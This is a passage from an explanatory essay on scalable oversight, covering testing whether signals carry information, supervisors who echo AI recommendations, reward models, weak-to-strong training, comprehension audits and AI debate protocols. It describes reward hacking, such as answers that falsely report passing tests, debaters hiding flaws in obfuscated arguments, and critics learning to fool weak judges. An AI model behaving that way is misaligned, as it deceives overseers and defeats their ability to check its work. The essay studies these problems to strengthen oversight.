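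The tester can also *replace the signal with noise*. The assistant keeps the person's profile and the conversation so far but receives random answers with the usual proportion of yeses. Nobody should act on the resulting messages. Suppose the man's real answers lead to "He wants the radio on" on 28 of 30 evenings, and random answers lead to it on 27 of 30. His answers then make almost no difference. The assistant may still be right, because he usually wants the radio on, but it should present the message as a prediction, not a request. On an evening when he wants silence, he would have little chance of getting it.

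Testing with noise takes none of the person's energy, because a computer supplies the answers. But some assistants may detect random answers and produce no message, even though they rely heavily on the profile when the answers look normal. The tester can catch this by *swapping principals*: sending one person's real signals to an assistant set up for somebody else. For example, Anna might signal that she wants the window open through an assistant that has only Ben's profile. If it reports that she wants Ben's favourite music, the message came from his profile. The wording may reasonably change after a swap, but the message should still ask for the window to be opened.

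Hiding the answer shows whether the right information gets through, while noise and swapping show only whether the message depends on the person at all. An assistant could pass those two tests and still misread every signal in the same way, for instance by treating each yes as a no. Before relying on a message about surgery or a will, a tester should therefore hide some answers in the same session, with the same software and helper.

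### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose the tester uses four equally likely pictures and the person communicates the right one in 10 of 12 trials. Someone whose signals carried no information would be right a quarter of the time, or 3 times in 12 on average. The chance that such a person would get at least 10 right is

[66 × 3² + 12 × 3 + 1] / 4¹² = 631 / 16,777,216,

or about 1 in 27,000. The three terms in the brackets count the ways of getting exactly 10, 11 and 12 right. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation. A leak, such as a reflection of the picture in a window, is a more serious worry, and the tester should look for one before celebrating.

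Even with this result, some messages may be unreliable. With 10 right out of 12, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 52 to 98 percent. The man with the implant would do about as well, with 9 right out of 12. Identifying one picture of four takes two yes-or-no answers, and if each is right 86.6 percent of the time, both are right 75 percent of the time.

The tester should fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance. Someone guessing will get 7 or more right 1.4 percent of the time, so 7 is a reasonable pass mark for a single session. But if a family holds ten sessions and reports only the best one, the chance of passing by guessing alone rises to 13 percent.

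A short test can also fail someone who is communicating. A person who conveys the right picture half the time is doing much better than chance, but will reach the pass mark of 7 out of 12 in only 39 percent of sessions. With 48 trials and a pass mark of 18, the same person would pass about 97 percent of the time, and someone guessing would pass about 4 percent. The tester can spread these trials over several days to avoid exhausting the person. If the person still fails, the tester can conclude that this method isn't working for them, but not that they have nothing to say.

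### Supervisors who echo the system

A supervisor's approval has the same problem if it only repeats what the system recommended. The record then shows that a human agreed to the action, although the system in effect approved its own work. To detect this, a tester can prepare actions that experts already know to be safe or harmful, and attach recommendations at random. The harmful actions must not run, whatever the supervisor decides. The results might look like this invented example:

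| | System recommends approval | System recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves safe actions | 95% | 10% |
| Supervisor approves harmful actions | 90% | 5% |

Changing the recommendation shifts the approval rate by 85 percentage points, while changing whether the action is harmful shifts it by only 5, so this supervisor is almost entirely passing on the system's opinion.

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands was a similar test, since the company knew which commands it had planted. Its testers missed 86.4 percent of them. If people approve safe commands about 97 percent of the time, an approval is only 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. Someone who was 90 percent sure that a command was safe should be 91 percent sure after seeing the approval.

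A company can apply the other two tests to a supervisor's approvals. It can shuffle past approvals among the actions and check whether they still predict which actions turned out well. If the shuffled approvals predict this as well as the real ones, the supervisor's judgement added nothing. The company can also give the same cases to someone with no relevant expertise. If that person approves the same actions as the supervisor, the supervisor's expertise is probably not affecting the decisions.

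Even a careful supervisor may echo the recommendation, because people tend to look for reasons to agree with an answer they have already seen, and a supervisor who can't assess the work has little else to go on. The company can reduce echoing by asking for a verdict before it reveals the recommendation, and by offering "I can't tell" as a third answer. Those answers show the company which cases need a better method of review, which an echoed yes would have hidden.

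## Extending a supervisor's few judgements to many decisions

Suppose an AI system takes four million actions a day, and a supervisor judges one action a minute for 400 minutes a day. The supervisor sees one action in 10,000, and would need about 27 years without a day off to review a single day's actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the system does harm 400 times a day, and the supervisor has about a 4 percent chance each day of seeing any of the harmful actions. The supervisor's judgements can influence the unseen actions only if some method generalises from them.

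### Reward models

The usual method is to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every output a score. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices. The standard formula is

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model expects people to choose A 88 percent of the time. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores, so the reward model judges millions of outputs that no person ever sees.

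Some of the scores are wrong, and the harder the system searches for high scores, the more of these errors it finds. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but gets the highest possible score, perhaps because it falsely reports that all tests passed. A system that keeps the best-scoring of ten answers will choose a useless one about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63 percent.

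Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023, with a fixed reward model standing in for people's true preferences. As training moved a system away from its original behaviour, the true quality of its answers first rose and then stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible improvement depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

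σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among the original system's answers, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, and K measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. The logarithm is natural, and it appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The system can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

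If p is 1 percent, one day of 400 comparisons supports a gain of at most 2.1σ, and 100 days support at most 3.7σ. The formula unrealistically treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. It still accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 choices made by a much larger one.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline in quality, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

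### Principles and comments

A supervisor who can write can send comments instead of single comparisons. At about 1.1 bits per character, a 200-character comment can carry up to 220 bits, as many as 550 comparisons at 0.40 bits each. Many of those bits only determine the wording, but a comment can also give the reason for a verdict, which the system would have to guess from a comparison.

A written principle can apply to even more decisions. "Ask before deleting anything that has no backup" covers every deletion the system considers, much as the man with ALS covered months of care by spelling out where he wanted his headrest. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model generates training data from a list of principles people wrote. The model still has to interpret the principles, for instance by deciding whether a month-old copy counts as a backup.

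Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far comments can reduce the number of judgements an expert has to make. One AI model learned to write 1,000-word short stories, and another learned to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger model played the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each sample and a score out of 100. In the most successful method, training worked as follows:

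1. The expert assesses several thousand samples, and a weaker model learns to imitate the assessments.
2. The system trains on the weaker model's scores.
3. Every few hundred training steps, the expert assesses what the system now produces, and the weaker model learns from these assessments too.

The researchers compared this with having the expert score every sample, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The table shows how much of that method's improvement each of the other methods achieved with fewer judgements.

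| How the weaker model learned to judge | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given a marking guide based on the expert's comments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on the expert's assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With more assessments, the story writer also reached 100 percent, using a third of the judgements. The marking guide helped with stories, but for experiment plans it was no better than the original instructions.

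The comments mattered more than the scores. When the weaker model learned from scores alone, the quality of the stories began to fall within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had as many judgements as the most expensive version. In another test, a model that learned from comments alone did as well as one that also saw the scores. When the researchers used the comments to write marking guides, targeting particular samples for comment, such as those where the weaker model's own scores varied most, worked no better than picking samples at random.

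Even the trained version for stories that needed the fewest assessments began with 3,000 and added 1,500 per round. If a person took ten minutes to read a story and comment on it, the first batch would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The study also doesn't show how well the method works with human experts, who may be less consistent than an AI model and will probably write less.

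### Specialists who can only say "not this"

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to say what disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to evaluate and improve an AI system using answers that only rule out an option.

Suppose a question has k equally likely answers and an expert rules out one. The uncertainty falls from log₂ k bits to log₂ (k − 1), so the label is worth

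log₂ k − log₂ (k − 1) = log₂ [k/(k − 1)] bits.

Ruling out one of four equally likely options gives 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits for naming the correct one. Ruling out the three wrong options one at a time gives 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit, which add up to the full 2. With 16 options, ruling out one gives only 0.09 bits.

These labels can still show how often an AI system is right. For each question, the researchers' procedure picks one of the k options at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is the answer. A yes gives a full answer, and a no rules out one wrong option at random. An AI that knows the answer never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out, while an AI that is wrong chooses it once in k − 1 times. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its accuracy is therefore

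A = (k − 1)q − (k − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 95 percent of the time picks the correct option 85 percent of the time. The next table shows how many "not this" labels it takes to estimate accuracy as precisely as one full answer does.

| Options | Bits in one "not this" | Labels needed if the AI is 80% accurate | Labels needed if the AI is 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
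| 4 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 11 | 41 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 18.5 | 71 |

Yin and colleagues tried this on standard multiple-choice tests in medicine, science and mathematics. With 300 full answers per test (120 for the smallest), their estimates of an AI's accuracy were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. Adding "not this" labels reduced the error to 1.4 points. They also used the labels to guide two programs that design multi-step procedures for answering questions. The resulting procedures beat seven that people had designed, on all three tests tried.

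The labels came from the tests' answer keys, so they contained no specialist mistakes. The formula would multiply the rate of any such mistakes by k − 1. If 5 percent of the labels wrongly ruled out the right answer, a perfect AI would appear to be 85 percent accurate with four options and only 25 percent accurate with 16. The random choice of option also matters, because specialists who could choose what to rule out might pick the most obviously wrong option, which even a poor AI would avoid.

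### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervising a system more capable than themselves. Researchers usually measure the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on true answers − supervisor)

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a score of 0 means the student is only as good as its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it could. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 80 percent, and a student trained on true answers 90 percent, the score is 0.67.

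Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. A model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2 and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap, although it was trained only to match the weaker model's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the stronger model can represent more than the weaker one, its training discourages it from fitting every label, or training stops before it learns the weaker model's mistakes.

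A student is likely to copy a supervisor's mistakes if they form a pattern it can learn. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a fifth of programs when judging whether they are safe. If the mistakes are random, the student will find no rule that predicts them and may still learn what makes code safe. But if the supervisor approves any program with confident comments, the student can learn to do the same. A less accurate supervisor with random mistakes may therefore be a better teacher than a more accurate one with consistent mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best supervisor for a student depends on which errors the student picks up.

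A student model is also more likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes when the two models resemble each other. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds this in a mathematical model of training on misleading correlations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that students gain more when their knowledge differs from their supervisors', but that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. People differ from language models in many ways, which should help, but a model trained on billions of pages of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them.

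Supervision works less well on material unfamiliar to the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a weak image classifier trained on ordinary photographs labelled distorted pictures, and a stronger student model learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion tested, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. The researchers propose using several weak supervisors. The student first trains on the pictures on which they all agree, then on all the pictures while learning how much weight to give each supervisor.

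Another remedy is to discard doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer was right. In a test on general-knowledge questions, the weak model was 43 percent accurate, and the student model scored 74 percent before training. Training on all the weak model's labels raised the student's score to 75 percent, while training on only those the network rated most likely to be right raised it to 81 percent, the same as training on true answers. However, the network must be trained on some questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It would also have no such internal activity to read from a human supervisor, so it would have to use other clues, such as how long the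 person hesitated.

AI systems have since found much better methods by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap on a set of chat comparisons. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 percent in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. But one of the new methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

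### Who can check what the model filled in?

At 0.40 bits each, the supervisor's 400 comparisons a day carry at most 160 bits. Critics of these methods object that everything else has to come from the strong model's own prior, and that nobody can check that part, because people need the model to generalise to cases they can't judge themselves. When the strong model disagrees with its supervisor, it may have corrected a mistake or replaced the supervisor's judgement with its own. The supervisor can't tell which, and researchers can only because they have the correct answers.

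Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe one of the best new methods, which uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak supervisor's labels with the strong model's prior. The less reliable the labels seem, the closer the result is to the prior. This is the right calculation if the prior is good, but if it isn't, the supervisor has little power to correct it.

The prior can also supply the wrong concept where supervision is missing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that draw out a model's knowledge with no labels, or with labels only for easier questions. When the task was to decide whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.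 No method was reliable, and combining several only partly helped.

One reply is that the prior is often good. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of answers by itself, choosing labels that were consistent and easy to predict from one another. An assistant trained with these labels scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

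The same study shows where this reply fails. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to pick the better of two poems without telling it about this preference. The model did no better than chance, though one sentence about the sun would have been enough to convey this preference. The supervisor's few bits are therefore most useful where their wishes differ from most people's.

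Another reply is that people who can't check everything can still check a sample thoroughly. Suppose experts spend a week on each of 50 cases where the student and supervisor disagreed, and find that the student was right in 45. The student's true success rate in such disagreements is then probably between 78 and 97 percent. This is a good answer for questions that experts can settle with enough time, such as whether a program has a security flaw. It doesn't help with questions they can't settle at all, and a sample of 50 will usually miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases.

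### Practice and comprehension audits

Reward models based on human comparisons are a standard part of training chatbots. There is much less evidence that companies use methods for supervising systems that outperform people. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. They argue that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human supervisors long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

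Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI projects and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per 1,000 lines by June 2026 than in early 2024. The number fell by 64 percent on changes that showed signs of AI use and by 54 percent on other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, although some of the new code may need fewer comments.

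The researchers propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
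3. Those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5 percent, 17 audits have a 42 percent chance of finding nothing, and it takes 90 to have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that people seem to have reviewed carelessly.

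Staff could cram for an audit, so the auditors would grade only what staff understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it, so the proposal favours outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose. No company has yet tried the idea.

An audit would detect approvals that only repeat the system's recommendation, because the person who gave them could not explain the work. But the proposal doesn't require staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do so reliably. So a team could pass the audit by explaining exactly how it collected comparisons and trained a reward model, without knowing how the model generalizes to cases nobody compared.

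## Making a hard question answerable by one verdict

Some work is too long or too difficult for a supervisor to judge as a whole. Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model's generalisation in such cases, while *debate* tries to make them possible for the supervisor to judge. Two AI systems argue about the answer, each attacking the weakest step in the other's case, until the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle by checking one small point. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way and rewarding the winner.

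*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI, the *claimant*, has written the code. Another, the *critic*, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The claimant traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library of ready-made code. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

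### From a long calculation to one number

Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose the claimant says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. In each round, the claimant splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the previous claim, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic points to a wrong one, and the next round covers that half.

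| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Claimed count for each half | True count for each half | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The claimant is now committed to saying that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so the critic wins. If the claimant had answered six and split the count truthfully each time, every path would have ended in a number that passed the check.

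Doubling the range adds only one round. A range of a million takes 20 rounds, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100, even though nobody could count the primes in it one by one.

The claimant can also write out the whole calculation at once and let the critic point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a calculation made of simple yes-or-no steps, the judge has to read at most

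log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits.

The critic needs 20 bits to point to one of 1,048,576 steps. The judge then reads that step's result and two inputs, bringing the total to 23 bits, and sends back one bit.

### Why a limited judge can settle harder questions

Irving and colleagues compare debate with complexity classes, which sort problems by difficulty. They model the judge as a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions, such as a timetable without clashes, may be hard to find but are easy to check.

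A critic adds the possibility of a reply. The claimant is right about question q if

there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a move x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

Each extra move lets the judge settle questions that are thought to be harder. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with moderate memory and unlimited time. One such problem is who wins a board game of limited length if both players play perfectly. The complete answer is an enormous tree of moves and replies, but the judge needs to see only one path through it. If both debaters argue as well as possible, the judge can get the right answer from that path, much as a novice can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by counting the final score.

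The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The question breaks down into steps that the judge can follow.
- The judge gets the last step right.
- Both debaters always find the best move, however much computation it takes.
- Neither debater is much more capable than the other.
- Each debater gains only by beating the other, so they don't collude.
- Debaters can't fake the evidence they show. If nobody reveals how a coin landed, no debate can settle it.

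These conditions hold only approximately for real people and real AI systems. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say experiments have to test. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) doubt that developers can count on equal ability, the right incentives and one truthful side.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computation was the first to cause trouble. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which appeared around 2020 when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error.

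Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. The dishonest claimant says it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. A quick test shows the critic that the number does have smaller factors, so at least one of the two statements is false. But a critic who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, so the critic has to guess, and guess again each time the claimant splits the range. If the flaw is in one of a million final steps, the critic has a one in a million chance of reaching it.

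In ordinary language, the dishonest debater chooses sub-claims that sound sensible and would probably be true if the answer were right, but have about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. If the debater makes ten such claims for a wrong answer, about five are false. Together the ten can support almost anything, but the critic may not know which ones to attack.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater says that every step is very probably sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater sometimes needed the judge to be at least 99 percent confident about individual steps, which is hard for a layperson.

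### What newer protocols give up

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solve the problem by making the claimant write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. The critic can then check it line by line, doing only polynomial work even if a dishonest claimant has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person might read a few sentences of a contract instead of the whole contract.

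*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a human can check can be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short. Human experts, too, can be rightly confident of many things that they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, has the claimant split the claim into parts and the critic estimate how probable each part is. The claimant then picks a part and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until a person judges the last one, so the protocol doesn't require the full argument. The claimant gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error.

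Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each part a 90 percent probability of being true. The claimant will most likely pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the claimant hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so hiding a flaw gains the claimant almost nothing.

Some honest arguments also lose. If a conclusion needs ten independent parts to all be true, and each is 90 percent likely, the conclusion is only about 35 percent likely. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions change little when their parts become slightly less certain. It also protects against dishonest claimants only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

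*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems and works on every question. Under this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the claimant loses, or choose a part to dispute.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and the claimant says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support. A critic who checks one of the papers counted as support at random therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 25 percent, chance of finding an error. Ten independent checks raise this to at least 94 percent. But if the claimant says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, the new protocol rejects the argument, because one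 wrongly counted paper would overturn it and the critic may have to check all 50 to find that paper.

The number of tries needed still rises quickly with depth. If each part is itself a vote among 99 parts, and so on for five levels, one try catches a lie with a probability of at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A 95 percent chance of catching it takes about 3,000 tries, compared with 9.5 billion final steps in the full argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only be queried.

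Rejecting fragile arguments makes sense when each step rests on a rough human judgement, but some important claims are fragile by nature. For example, the claim that a program has no back doors is false if even one line is bad. Such claims may need the older method, with its full written argument.

Chen and colleagues show that a second debater may be unnecessary for arguments that aren't fragile. If a conclusion would survive errors in up to 5 percent of the human judgements behind it, it can be false only if more than 5 percent of them are wrong, and checking 59 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding an error. Their protocols also prevent the AI from changing its story once it knows what the judge will check.

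### Can debaters learn what the judge accepts?

All these proofs take the judge's standards as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out the main problem, because a system in training has to discover those standards from verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues also reject worst-case complexity as the measure of what debate can achieve. Even a superhuman AI is a physical machine, so it probably can't solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned what natural cases are like. Lechner and colleagues therefore ask how many mistakes debaters make while learning.

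In their model, questions arrive one at a time. The claimant proposes an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer. The researchers draw a tree of all the ways the questions, arguments and verdicts could unfold, and define the *debate learning dimension* as the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can force. They prove that this number is the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate and don't choose at random. If it is infinite, those debaters can't guarantee any limit.

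Opposing debaters can learn much less than cooperating ones. In one example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake no matter how many questions they face, while opposing debaters can be wrong about half of the questions.

Another example shows what can go wrong when the critic has a poor objective. The same question is asked repeatedly, with two possible answers and two possible supporting arguments. One argument is conclusive, while with the other the judge accepts whatever the critic says. A critic that only tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because in the worst case it loses every round. If the claimant starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, which it does a quarter of the time, the critic may agree with the claimant forever. If training instead penalises the critic only for losses it could have avoided, the expected number of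 mistakes is at most 1.5.

A wrong verdict in debate can also cause more mistakes than a false label in ordinary online learning. In online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label, k false labels cause roughly k extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. In debate, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of k times the learning dimension in mistakes, so twenty wrong verdicts with a dimension of ten could cause about 200, ignoring constants.

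The case for cooperation is weaker than these examples suggest. Cooperating debaters have to aim for the right answer, and debate sets systems against each other because developers can't assume they will. The examples are also artificial, and nobody has measured the dimension for a real judge. The result about wrong verdicts is more worrying, since human judges make many mistakes.

### Experiments with human judges

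The 2018 paper tested debate only with programs. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them. These debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which made honesty easier to defend than it is in a debate held in words.

Early results with people were mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did better with debate, partly because human consultants often obscured the relevant evidence.

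A fairer comparison is with an adviser who is usually right, as a good AI system is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent after the conversation, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting every chatbot answer.

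People were right about 82 percent of the time when the chatbot's answer was right, and 38 percent when it was wrong. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but gave no significant advantage overall. In a second study, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can therefore persist even when people are able to check the answers.

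Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger trial with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the development in their question. For some participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer.

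| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from ordinary debate and the weighted vote were statistically significant. But the debate group started well below chance, so random guessing would also have raised its score, to about 50 percent. The evidence is stronger when the sample also includes the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In this combined sample, 61.3 percent answered correctly after the debate, which is hard to explain by guessing.

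Even so, a verdict that is right 61.3 percent of the time carries at most 0.04 bits, a tenth of what a rater who is right 85 percent of the time sends with one comparison. Pooling verdicts into weighted votes raises this to up to 0.07 bits per vote, although the researchers calculated these votes afterwards from judgements they had already collected. Verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence were right 74 percent of the time. Discussing the debate in a group did not help.

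Results for AI judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate may still be useful for training with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics through debate exploited a weaker judge's errors less than a model trained on that judge's direct ratings. With an even weaker judge, this exploitation appeared sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for the difference. The researchers warn that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given gap in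 ability between the overseer and the supervised system. All four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Who frames the last question?

A partner who asks a locked-in man a well-prepared question does much the same job as two debaters. Suppose the man has to decide where to live, and after much work his nurse asks, "Would you rather go home or stay here?" He can answer with one bit, but the nurse has chosen the two options and what to tell him about each. If he would go home only with a night carer and nobody mentions one, he may answer "stay". He could spell out the condition himself using partner-assisted scanning, though it might take half an hour.

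Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters who could mislead a judge in the same way, by making only true statements that added up to a false impression. Their remedy lets the honest side move the dispute to the broader question of which answer is better given everything both sides have said. For the locked-in man, the equivalent is a "none of these" option.

The man has one advantage over the judge, who can hear a fair debate and still be wrong about the software, because the man is the authority on where he wants to live. But the man usually has only one partner, which is closer to consultancy than to a debate with two sides. Before a serious decision, the nurse could ask someone who favours the other option to explain it to him, and later repeat the question with the options reversed to check that he isn't just picking whichever comes first.

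Suppose the options include what he wants 80 percent of the time, and his implant conveys his choice correctly 86.6 percent of the time. The nurse learns what he wants at most 69 percent of the time. A perfect implant would raise that limit to 80 percent. Keeping his current implant but always including what he wants among the options would raise it to 86.6 percent.
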